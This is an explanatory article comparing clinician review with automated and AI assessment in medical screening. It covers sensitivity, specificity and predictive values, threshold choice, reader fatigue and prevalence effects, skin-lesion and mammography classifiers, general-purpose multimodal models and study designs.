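# Clinician review and automated assessment in medical screening

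## What a screening decision is and how its errors are counted

Medical screening is the search for a disease in people who have no symptoms of it, at a stage when treatment may do more good than it would later. Someone takes an image or a sample, such as an X-ray of the breast or chest, a photograph of the back of the eye, or cells from the cervix. A reader then interprets it. The reader may be a clinician or software that turns the image into a score or a suggested diagnosis. The screening decision is whether to clear the person or send them for further assessment, based on that reading.

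A screening decision is narrower than a diagnosis because the reader only has to sort people. *NHS screening explained*, a UK government guide, compares screening to a sieve. Most people pass through, which means they have a low chance of the condition, and those who stay in the sieve get the investigation that can show whether they have it. Nearly all of the people screened are healthy. *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), written for policy-makers by the World Health Organization's European office, warns that many people bear the harms of screening without any prospect of benefit because they never had cancer to find.

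### Screening and triage

Population screening and targeted screening are for apparently healthy people, while triage is for patients who have noticed a problem. In population screening, a health service invites everyone in some broad group. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises ministers on such programmes, and its *Updated definition of targeted screening will help clarify remit* (2022) describes the groups as large and generally at low risk. Targeted screening invites only people at higher risk, such as heavy smokers. In triage, a general practitioner (GP) has found the patient's problem suspicious and the remaining decision is whether a specialist needs to see it and, if so, how urgently.

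Skin lesion assessment in the UK is triage. A GP refers the patient to an urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant then takes pictures through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and either a dermatologist assesses them remotely (teledermatology) or a machine assesses them first. The word "screening" is still used for this practice. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), the Skin Analytics machine behind most of the UK evidence, has a stated purpose of "screening, triage and assessment". *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) covers only lesions that a GP has already referred. It was published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England.

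Disease is more common among people referred by a GP than among people who answer a screening invitation, because the GP has already filtered the referred group. This difference affects the error counts, so a result from one group does not apply to the other.

### One thousand referred lesions

Suppose GPs refer 1,000 skin lesions, of which 60 are cancer. The prevalence is then 6%, which matches NICE's figure for urgent skin referrals. Suppose also that whoever or whatever reads the lesions, human or machine, flags 95% of the cancers and clears 70% of the other lesions.

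| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| Cleared | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, here 57 of 60. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, here 658 of 940. Calculating either one requires knowing who has cancer. Investigators determine this from a reference standard, the finding they take as the truth, such as a biopsy result or later follow-up.

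A patient who receives a result doesn't know whether they have the disease, so they need the proportions within a row of the table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 57 of 339, or about 17%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 658 of 661, or 99.5%. A patient whose lesion the reader flags therefore still has about a five-in-six chance of not having cancer.

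The negative predictive value of 99.5% is the highest of the four numbers but the weakest evidence of skill. Someone who cleared all 1,000 lesions without looking at them would be right about 940, a negative predictive value of 94%. A reader with the same specificity who caught only half of the cancers would miss 30 of them and still reach 95.6%. The reduction in risk is more informative. Before the reading, 60 lesions in 1,000 were cancer; among the cleared ones, the rate is about 4.5 in 1,000, a thirteenfold fall.

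Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. If the same reader screens 10,000 people from a healthier population, of whom 60 have cancer, the reader again finds 57 and misses 3, but false alarms rise to 2,982. Positive predictive value drops below 2% and negative predictive value rises to 99.96%, even though the reader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. This is why a specificity of 70% might be adequate for referred patients but would be far too low for the general population, where most cancer tests need 98% or more, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. At 98%, false alarms in the larger group would fall to about 199, and positive predictive value would rise to 22%.

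*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity, unlike the predictive values, as stable properties of a test, but cautions that they can vary with the study population. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) published counts that show why this caveat matters in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. At two English hospital trusts using the same version of the DERM software, specificity for cancer was 45.0% in Birmingham and 33.1% in West Suffolk.

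A later version of DERM, again in Birmingham, had results close to those in the invented example. It labelled 178 of 180 cancers as cancer, a sensitivity of 98.9%, and 1,559 of 2,405 other lesions as something else. Its positive predictive value was 17.4% and its negative predictive value 99.9%. These figures depend on what counts as a hit. If only melanoma counts, the skin cancer that causes most of the deaths, sensitivity on the same lesions was 100% and positive predictive value 10.7%. If every lesion that ought to stay on the pathway counts, including pre-cancers, sensitivity was 87.4% and positive predictive value 58.3%. The two cancers that DERM failed to label as cancer still went on to a specialist, because it had labelled them as Bowen's disease, which Thomas and colleagues class as pre-malignant.

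### Where the threshold comes from

A machine usually gives each case a score, often an estimated probability of disease, and flags the case if the score is above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The 95% and 70% in the example therefore describe a reader at one threshold.

Researchers describe a machine across all its settings by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is widely used, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024)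 point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then clear everybody at any ordinary threshold.

On one view, choosing a threshold is a medical judgement about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. One example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide between extensive and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%. This means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer, which treats the benefit of the right operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. In general, a threshold probability *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each true case. When asked about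 the ovarian model, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting up to 19 and 1.5 false alarms per cancer.

The same formula explains why GPs refer so many people who don't have cancer. NICE's guideline on suspected cancer generally recommends urgent referral once the risk that symptoms come from cancer reaches 3%. The guideline group chose that figure after weighing the financial costs and clinical harms. A 3% threshold implies that GPs refer up to 32 people without cancer for each person who has it.

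According to Thomas and colleagues, Skin Analytics instead set DERM's thresholds to meet sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and some pre-cancers. Van Calster and colleagues are wary of this kind of reasoning. They write that a demand for 90% sensitivity, though reasonable at face value, can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, and so very different trade-offs between missed cancers and false alarms. They also reject the common statistical shortcut of maximising sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats the two errors as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

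### The cost of each error, and who finds out

A false alarm causes the patient some worry, leads to a further test, and takes up a health service appointment. How serious this is depends on the follow-up test. A skin biopsy is a small procedure, but laparoscopy, the keyhole surgery that may follow a suspicion of ovarian cancer, is a larger one. WHO also lists complications, such as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy, and the strain on already stretched diagnostic services.

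A missed cancer delays treatment, and with melanoma the delay may determine whether the patient survives. A clear result may also lead the patient or their doctor to ignore symptoms that would otherwise have worried them. Another harm is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. The table of 1,000 lesions cannot show this harm because it records such a finding as a success.

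False alarms are also easier to notice than missed cancers. When a dermatologist examines the flagged lesion or a pathologist examines the biopsy, the record shows that the flag was wrong. A person whom the reader clears gets no follow-up test, so a missed cancer goes on growing until the patient comes back, perhaps months later, and even then someone has to connect the new diagnosis with the old image. Population programmes partly solve this problem by inviting people again at fixed intervals, which skin pathways don't do for patients they discharge. The programmes can then count interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

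This affects the published figures. If nobody traces the three missed cancers among the 1,000 lesions, the records contain only 57 cancers, all flagged, and the reader's sensitivity is calculated as 100%.

This could have happened in the DERM data, though it is hard to tell how much. For the service as a whole, Thomas and colleagues counted a discharged lesion as a miss only if it came back as cancer within six months, so one that came back later would not have lowered the result. Some lesions also had no biopsy. For those that looked harmless, the reference standard could be a dermatologist's opinion, and Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, estimate that such opinions may label about 1 in 20 cancers as benign.

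They were replying to Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), whose commentary shares the original paper's title. The commentators had noticed that confirmed cancers fell from 15.9% of Birmingham cases to 8.0% after the new version of DERM arrived, and they suspected that many cancers were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. The reply denied that the study had counted such patients as benign, but conceded that with fuller follow-up "further missed cases of cancer may emerge". Any such cases would lower the published sensitivity.

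### Who does the reading

A clinician is a person who holds a clinical licence, which is legal permission to practise. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors. The GMC's *Revalidation and the licence to practise* distinguishes registration, which shows that a doctor has the right qualification, from the licence, which gives legal authority for activities such as prescribing. To keep the licence, a doctor must revalidate through regular appraisals and evidence of being up to date and fit to practise. In the United States, each state has its own medical board. *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists the requirements as a medical degree, at least a year of postgraduate training, a national examination and checks on fitness, with renewal usually every one or two years. The boards also investigate complaints and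 discipline doctors, who can lose their licences. An American licence covers medicine in general rather than a specialty, and none of the requirements involves measuring a doctor's sensitivity, so the licence is weak evidence of how well its holder reads a dermoscopic image.

Clinicians and machines divide the reading in four ways:

1. A clinician reads alone, with no machine. This includes double reading, common in breast screening, where two clinicians interpret the same case and a further reader or a panel settles any disagreement.
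2. A machine assists a clinician, who still decides every case. Clinician review belongs here: the machine assesses the case first and a clinician then checks it, which UK skin cancer documents call a "second read".
3. A machine replaces one of the two readers in double reading, so that one clinician still looks at each image.
4. The machine clears cases autonomously. When its result is negative, no clinician looks at the image.

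Autonomous clearing removes clinician review only for the cases the machine clears. In the arrangement NICE describes for DERM, a dermatologist still reviews every case the machine labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Of the 1,000 lesions, a clinician therefore sees the 339 flagged ones and can correct the 282 false alarms among them. No clinician sees the other 661, which include the three missed cancers. A service could try to catch those three by having a clinician review every cleared lesion, which would mean looking at about 220 lesions for each cancer present.

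## How a clinician and an image classifier each read a case

In the English breast screening programme, a reader works through the mammograms of about 40 women in a batch, all from one machine on one day. Each woman has four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles, and often earlier mammograms for comparison. A dermatologist doing teledermatology usually has a close-up through the dermatoscope, a wider photograph of the area and the referral notes, which may give the patient's age, how long the lesion has been there and whether it has changed.

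### Search, recognition and decision

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages in reading a mammogram: search, recognition and decision. An expert starts with the image as a whole and can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that it contains something abnormal. This first impression guides a closer search of particular areas. According to earlier work cited in *Hip fracture or not?*, an experiment with hip X-rays, novices search less well, partly because irrelevant parts of the image distract them. The expert then has to recognise what they see, such as whether a white patch is a tumour or overlapping normal tissue. Finally, they decide whether it is suspicious enough to recall the woman for further tests.

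A reader can miss a cancer at any of these stages. They may never look at it, may look straight at it and take it for normal tissue, or may find it suspicious but not suspicious enough to recall the patient.

A reading form has room for little beyond "clear" and "recall", but a clinician can act on anything they see. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a large English trial, the first readers rejected the images of 12,426 women, about 1%, as too poor to interpret. A dermatologist can likewise ask for a sharper photograph. They may also notice a second, more important lesion at the edge of the picture that the GP never mentioned. If a study scores only the answer about the referred lesion, the dermatologist gets no credit for noticing the second one.

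### Reading times, minimum volumes and caps

Experts spend less than a minute on most mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) found a median of 36 seconds per woman in English data, and a mean of 69 because a minority of cases took far longer. Bristow, Potterton and Lunt timed 11 readers in Gateshead at 40 seconds per digital mammogram in *Every second counts* (2011). Four consultants took a median of 17 seconds in *A comparison of reading times in full-field digital mammography*, which excluded the time for displaying and reporting the images. The same consultants took 66 seconds over tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of slices for the reader to scroll through.

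Reading times also give some idea of how readers miss cancers. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, an analysis of a screening trial in Oslo, reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms that every reader scored as normal and 88 seconds for those where the reader correctly flagged a cancer. Readers spent 48 seconds on ordinary mammograms where they missed a cancer, compared with 32 on normal ones. The extra time suggests that they often noticed something and dismissed it. But in 10 of 50 misses, the reader spent less time than on a typical normal case, which looks more like a failure to spot the cancer at all.

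Each reader in the English programme must read at least 5,000 cases a year, audit their results against those of their peers and take an annual test on a standard set of mammograms. At an average of 69 seconds each, 5,000 cases take about 96 hours to read. They contain roughly 44 cancers that the programme will detect, so a doctor who read only 500 would see about four.

Many readers interpret far more cases than the minimum. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reports between 20,080 and 74,028 cases per reader over four years at one English centre, or roughly 5,000 to 18,500 a year. The radiologists in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study, each read more than 6,500 cases a year.

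In cervical screening, US law allows cytotechnologists, who search slides of cells through a microscope, to examine no more than 100 slides in any 24 hours. The laboratory must also set each of them a personal limit based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a performance target. The American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012) quoted these rules in a public comment and pointed out that they predate automated screening.

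New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides over at least eight hours, or six minutes a slide. The limits are higher when a machine assists with the search. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a maximum of 200 slides a day for the first such device, which it approved in 2003, and 170 for a rival about five years later. Two hundred slides in eight hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each.

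### How often experts miss and disagree

Double reading doesn't catch every cancer. Among the 1,069,566 women in the 2024 English analysis, screening detected 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. Screening therefore found about 81% of the total. Some of the other 19% grew after the mammogram, so 19% is an upper limit on the share that readers overlooked.

In the 2016 trial, the two readers disagreed about 3.5% of women. Most women have nothing suspicious to disagree about, so a more useful comparison is with the 4.2% whom the programme recalled. There were about five disagreements for every six recalls. Thirteen centres used a single third reader to settle disagreements, and 33 used a group. In 30 of the 46 centres, the computer system let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so fully independent readings might have differed more often. Readers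 also vary in how cautious they are. At the centre with the 2012 workload figures, individual readers' recall rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.9%.

Dermatologists can disagree much more when they assess photographs taken by patients. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared each of three US dermatologists with the other two on 78 cases. Each dermatologist listed up to three possible diagnoses per case. A dermatologist's first choice matched the other two's joint first choice only 28.6% of the time, although 74.4% of the lists shared at least one diagnosis with either colleague's. The selection favoured difficult cases, and there were 370 conditions to choose from. Agreement on the screening decision should be higher, because two dermatologists who gave different names to a harmless rash would still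 both clear the patient.

### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes laboratory searches in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. The effect matters in screening because cancers are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America.

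Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts show the same effect at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large US hospital, gradually enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

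The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in the clinic, so those seven were plainly visible to experts who were expecting cancer. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. The 30% isn't an estimate of how many cancers screening misses in general, because the researchers deliberately included some that an earlier reader had overlooked.

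The experiment's weakness is that its two settings differed in more than prevalence. A recall in the laboratory does not send a real woman for a biopsy, so the radiologists may have flagged cases more readily there. Evans and colleagues respond that the radiologists' motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients. They also argue that an ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their daily cases were cancer. The laboratory searches with non-experts help address this weakness because they varied only prevalence and produced the same pattern.

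The usual explanation is that readers change their threshold. When cancer is rare, they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they flag something, but they can still tell cancer from normal tissue about as well. This fits an earlier experiment by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence did not affect radiologists' area under the ROC curve. Expertise affects the direction of the change. In the hip X-ray experiment, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields and dentists reported more fractures.

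The effect complicates any plan for a machine to clear the easiest cases first. Removing normal mammograms raises the prevalence of cancer among those left, and radiologists may then miss fewer cancers and recall more healthy women. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this arrangement on real mammograms and shows that a machine less accurate than the radiologist can still improve the pair's sensitivity at some false-alarm rates. But the calculation assumes that the radiologist's threshold stays fixed, which the paper calls unlikely.

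### Fatigue and the CO-OPS trial

Radar operators in the Second World War missed more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and psychologists have since believed that people detect less the longer they search. If this were true of mammograms, readers would be more likely to miss cancers in women at the end of a batch, especially if both readers went through the batch in the same order and were tired by the time they reached those women.

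The 2016 English trial, CO-OPS (Changing Case Order to Optimise Patterns of Performance in Screening), tested an inexpensive remedy. Software randomly assigned each batch to the control or intervention group. In the control group, both readers went through the batch in the same order. In the intervention group, the second reader went through it in reverse, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman's case. Past records from eight centres had suggested that this might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

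The trial ran for a year at each of 46 centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Reversing the order made no detectable difference:

| | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

The confidence interval for the extra cancers ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The hoped-for gain of one in 2,000, or 0.05 points, is just above that range. However, the batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so fatigue might have set in only later.

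In a 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many women's mammograms each expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes. Sensitivity stayed level over up to 200 women, which is more than two hours of reading for most experts. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55. The experts were recalling fewer healthy women without measurably missing more cancers. The effect also appeared among experts who read the same mammograms in reverse order, so easier cases at the end of a batch don't explain it.

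The researchers suggest that the experts' threshold rises as they read more cases. In England, this seems to have reduced mainly false alarms. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar fall in false alarms, 19% over the first 100 cases, but also a fall of about 5% in detected cancers. That study left out interval cancers, so it couldn't measure sensitivity.

Fatigue may still matter in other settings, because English mammogram readers choose their own pace and breaks. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Serious discrepancies between their first interpretation and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. The English result therefore gives good reason to doubt rules that force frequent breaks on people doing short, self-paced sessions, such as the 10- to 15-minute limits in cervical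 screening, but it doesn't justify dismissing fatigue at the end of a long shift.

### From image to score to action

An image classifier is software that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. In screening, it is usually one part of a longer procedure. First, staff or software check that the case is eligible. A classifier for skin lesions, for example, might exclude lesions under a nail or in a scar. A second check looks for blur, bad lighting or a lesion that doesn't fit in the frame, ideally while the patient is still there for another photograph.

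The image then goes through a neural network, which is a long series of calculations on the brightness and colour of each pixel. The early layers of the network respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into more complicated patterns. The last layer produces a raw score for every diagnosis on the list, and a standard formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The formula raises e to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

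Here is an invented example with three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Raw score | e to that power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.77 |
| Melanoma | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.06 |

Mole has by far the highest score, but the software still flags the lesion if the threshold for melanoma is 0.10, because the melanoma score is 0.17. A final rule turns the flag into an action, such as an urgent appointment with a dermatologist.

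The network's scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. They feed in images whose diagnoses they know, preferably from biopsies. For each image, the training software calculates a penalty, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the share given to the correct diagnosis. If the lesion in the table was a melanoma, the penalty is 1.77. With a share of 0.90 for melanoma, it would have been 0.11. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Esteva and colleagues used about 130,000 images in the best-known early skin classifier, as Dolphin and Knowles recount. To measure accuracy, developers then need images not used in training, since a network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities.

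Training never separates the diagnoses completely, so moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose five cancers score 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.04, and five harmless lesions score 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.15 catches four of the cancers and causes one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.03 catches the fifth cancer but flags four of the five harmless lesions. Raising it to just above 0.30 avoids the false alarm but also misses the cancer at 0.17. Only a better network or a better image can reduce both errors together.

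A trained classifier gives the same image the same score whether it comes first or two-hundredth, and however rare cancer has been that day, so it doesn't have the prevalence effect that human readers show. But its threshold also stays the same when the type of patient changes and a different balance of errors would make sense, unless someone notices and resets it.

The calculation takes seconds at most, but a photographer or radiographer still has to take every image, and a clinician still has to see everyone who is flagged. Based on the English average, a machine that replaced both readers in double-read breast screening would save a little over two minutes of expert time per woman, or about 77,000 hours across a programme of 2 million women a year. But it wouldn't shorten mammography appointments or free any biopsy slots.

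### Where classifiers fail

Poor images are a problem, especially when patients take their own. In the public collection that Dolphin and Knowles used, all three dermatologists judged the pictures good enough to assess in only 318 of 716 cases. Software can also reject poor pictures if its developers have built in a quality check. Without one, the network produces shares that add up to 1 even for a blurred photograph.

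Rikhye and colleagues, cited by Dolphin and Knowles, compared photographs taken by clinicians with those taken by patients. They traced most of the classifiers' loss of accuracy to a different mix of conditions rather than to worse pictures, so image quality may not be the main difficulty.

The extreme case is a condition missing from the classifier's list. The network in the table has three possible answers, so when it is shown a rare tumour that is none of them, it still divides its probability among them and may give the highest probability to a mole. A dermatologist who has never seen the condition can at least say they don't know what it is. Developers can add an "other" category, but its training images can only show conditions that somebody thought to include.

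A classifier can also do badly on groups who are rare in its training data. If 2% of the images are of people with dark skin, those images contribute roughly 2% of the total penalty, so training can lower the average penalty while barely reducing errors for that group. Audits of the first generation of skin classifiers found gaps between skin types. An overall accuracy figure hides these gaps because a small group has little effect on the average.

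Some gaps in accuracy between groups have causes other than a shortage of data. *A Density-Informed Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Improving Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that a mammography classifier had a sensitivity of 96% in women with fatty breasts but 68% in women with dense ones. Both figures are rough because there were only 55 cancers. Women with dense breasts made up almost half of those tested, and dense tissue can hide a tumour from radiologists as well. More training images would help only where the tumour has left some trace in the image.

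New equipment causes less obvious problems. A different camera or a software update may alter an image's colour, contrast and sharpness. A clinician can easily allow for this, but a network calculates its scores from pixel values, so the scores may drift even though the lesions are the same. If a hospital photographed most of its cancers with one device and most of its moles with another, a network could also learn to use the device as a false clue to the diagnosis. It is therefore safest to test a classifier on images from the clinic that plans to use it. Different cameras are one possible reason why DERM's specificity was lower in West Suffolk than in Birmingham.

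### General-purpose models as readers

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products can also interpret medical images. They are multimodal models, which take images as well as text and reply in words. Their answers are not limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, and the user can include the patient's history or ask a follow-up question. Their developers trained them for general use rather than for one kind of medical image.

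AI models have improved quickly at naming difficult diagnoses. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 hard cases, each with a single correct answer visible in the image. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. A few months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, above the trainees, as the team reported in CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

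In 2026 the team ran a larger version with 200 cases and 16 models, and changed the scoring. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But under the new scoring, the radiologists earned 989 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Several models would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" more often, which matters in screening because doubtful cases are the ones that most need to be passed to someone else.

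Naming a rare disease is also a different task from screening. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to screening. They gave mammograms from 179 women to three radiologists and four models from early 2026. The radiologists were right about whether a biopsy was necessary in 85% to 90% of cases, and the models in 61% to 75%. Two other radiologists had decided which answers counted as correct, which may have favoured the human readers.

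The estimates of how likely each lesion was to be cancer are more interesting, because they were checked against a tissue sample or long follow-up. The models' areas under the ROC curve were between 0.66 and 0.73, against 0.81 to 0.88 for the radiologists. Much of the models' weakness was in finding the lesion. When the researchers supplied an outline of it, the models' areas rose to between 0.76 and 0.87, and the two best models were statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists, who had worked without outlines.

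*ABRA* (2026), a test in which models operate a radiology viewer, provides similar evidence. No model marked lesions correctly in more than 25% of tasks when it had to find them itself, but the models completed 69% to 100% of the same kind of task when they were given the findings. Low resolution may be one cause. *Mammo-FM* (2025) notes that general models often work on a reduced version of the mammogram, in which microcalcifications, tiny specks that can be an early sign of cancer, may vanish. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) addresses this problem.

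This weakness should matter less for skin lesions, since the GP has already pointed to the lesion and the photographer has centred it. Dolphin and Knowles tested three cheaper models on their 78 cases. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the joint first choice of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, against 28.6% for the third dermatologist. On the looser test of any shared diagnosis, the model scored 68.4% against the third dermatologist's 74.4%. The study measured agreement with dermatologists rather than with biopsy results, and most skin complaints that people photograph are not suspected cancers. For melanoma, Frederickson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPT Fusion*, still describe general models as less accurate than specialised networks. In the mock radiology examinations of *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), no general-purpose model passed any sheet, although the vendor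 of a competing specialised model ran that test.

A screening service that used a chatbot would also have trouble setting the balance between false alarms and misses. In studies covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, ChatGPT-4o had a sensitivity for melanoma of 96.5% on dermoscopic images with a lower specificity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the reverse pattern, and nobody had chosen either balance. A manufacturer can shift a classifier's balance by changing its threshold, but a chatbot that replies in words has no threshold to change. Asking the model to rate its own confidence is a poor substitute, because in the skin test the ratings were too high and hardly related to the difficulty of the case. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details made Claude Sonnet 4.6 better on all four measures of agreement and Gemini worse on all four, so even a sensible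 change to the prompt needs new testing.

A medical device certificate covers a particular product and its intended use, meaning what it is for and how it is to be used. In September 2026, for example, the company Vara announced European certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening (cited in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The manufacturer has to specify which images the device accepts and what its output means, and supply evidence for that use. A hospital that put mammograms into a general chatbot would have to do this work itself, and repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model.

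## How accuracy and throughput are compared

Researchers have compared machines with clinicians in four main kinds of study. Contests on selected images provide the weakest evidence, and tests on archived cases are somewhat better. Prospective studies, in which machine and clinician assess the same new patients, are stronger, and randomised trials are the strongest. The early claims that machines matched specialists came from contests and tests on archived cases.

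### Contests on selected images

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, ran the best-known comparison of dermatologists with a neural network. They showed three sets of lesion images to at least 21 dermatologists, who said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. Biopsy had already confirmed every lesion's diagnosis. One set mixed common skin cancers with seborrhoeic keratoses, and the other two mixed melanomas with moles.

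Each dermatologist's answers gave one sensitivity and one specificity, while the network's scores gave an ROC curve. Most of the dermatologists fell below the curve. For each of these, there was a threshold at which the network would have caught the same share of cancers with fewer false alarms. That threshold could differ between dermatologists, but a clinic has to choose one before it knows the results.

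The images also differed from those seen in a clinic. Cancers made up 48%, 25% and 64% of the three sets, compared with about 6% of urgent skin referrals. Esteva and colleagues removed blurred and distant pictures, and a dermatologist who wasn't taking the test removed any with too little detail. Each test included only two kinds of lesion, so nobody had to consider a third. All the harmless lesions had been biopsied, so the sets left out the many that no doctor would biopsy. Esteva and colleagues called for further research in clinics, on the full range of lesions seen there.

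The dermatologists also could not question the patients. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes another comparison, by Haenssle and colleagues, in which 58 dermatologists first saw a dermoscopic image alone, then with clinical information and more pictures of the patient. Their median specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. Sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, though that increase could have been due to chance. A comparison that leaves out this information therefore understates how accurate dermatologists can be.

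Radiologists reading mammograms in a test know that no woman will be recalled because of their answers, so they read differently than they would in practice. Recruiting more readers doesn't fix this, but such tests can still help answer questions about the images themselves. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 British mammograms. It checked both whether they had flagged the right breast and where in the breast the mark was. Checking only the breast would credit the system with finding a cancer even if it had marked a harmless spot elsewhere in the same breast.

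### Archived cases and the 2021 review

In a retrospective study, researchers run archived images through the automated system and compare its output with the decisions clinicians made during routine screening. The archive can include everyone a programme screened, so that cancer is as rare in the study as it is in practice.

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a system on British and American archives and reported that it could surpass human experts. In the American archive of 3,097 women, the system had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 48% and 81% for the original radiologists. These figures come from *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), a review that the UK National Screening Committee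 commissioned to decide whether such systems were ready for its breast screening programme. Freeman and colleagues noted that the American radiologists had been less accurate than is usual in the US or Europe, but couldn't tell whether this was because the cases were harder or the radiologists less skilled.

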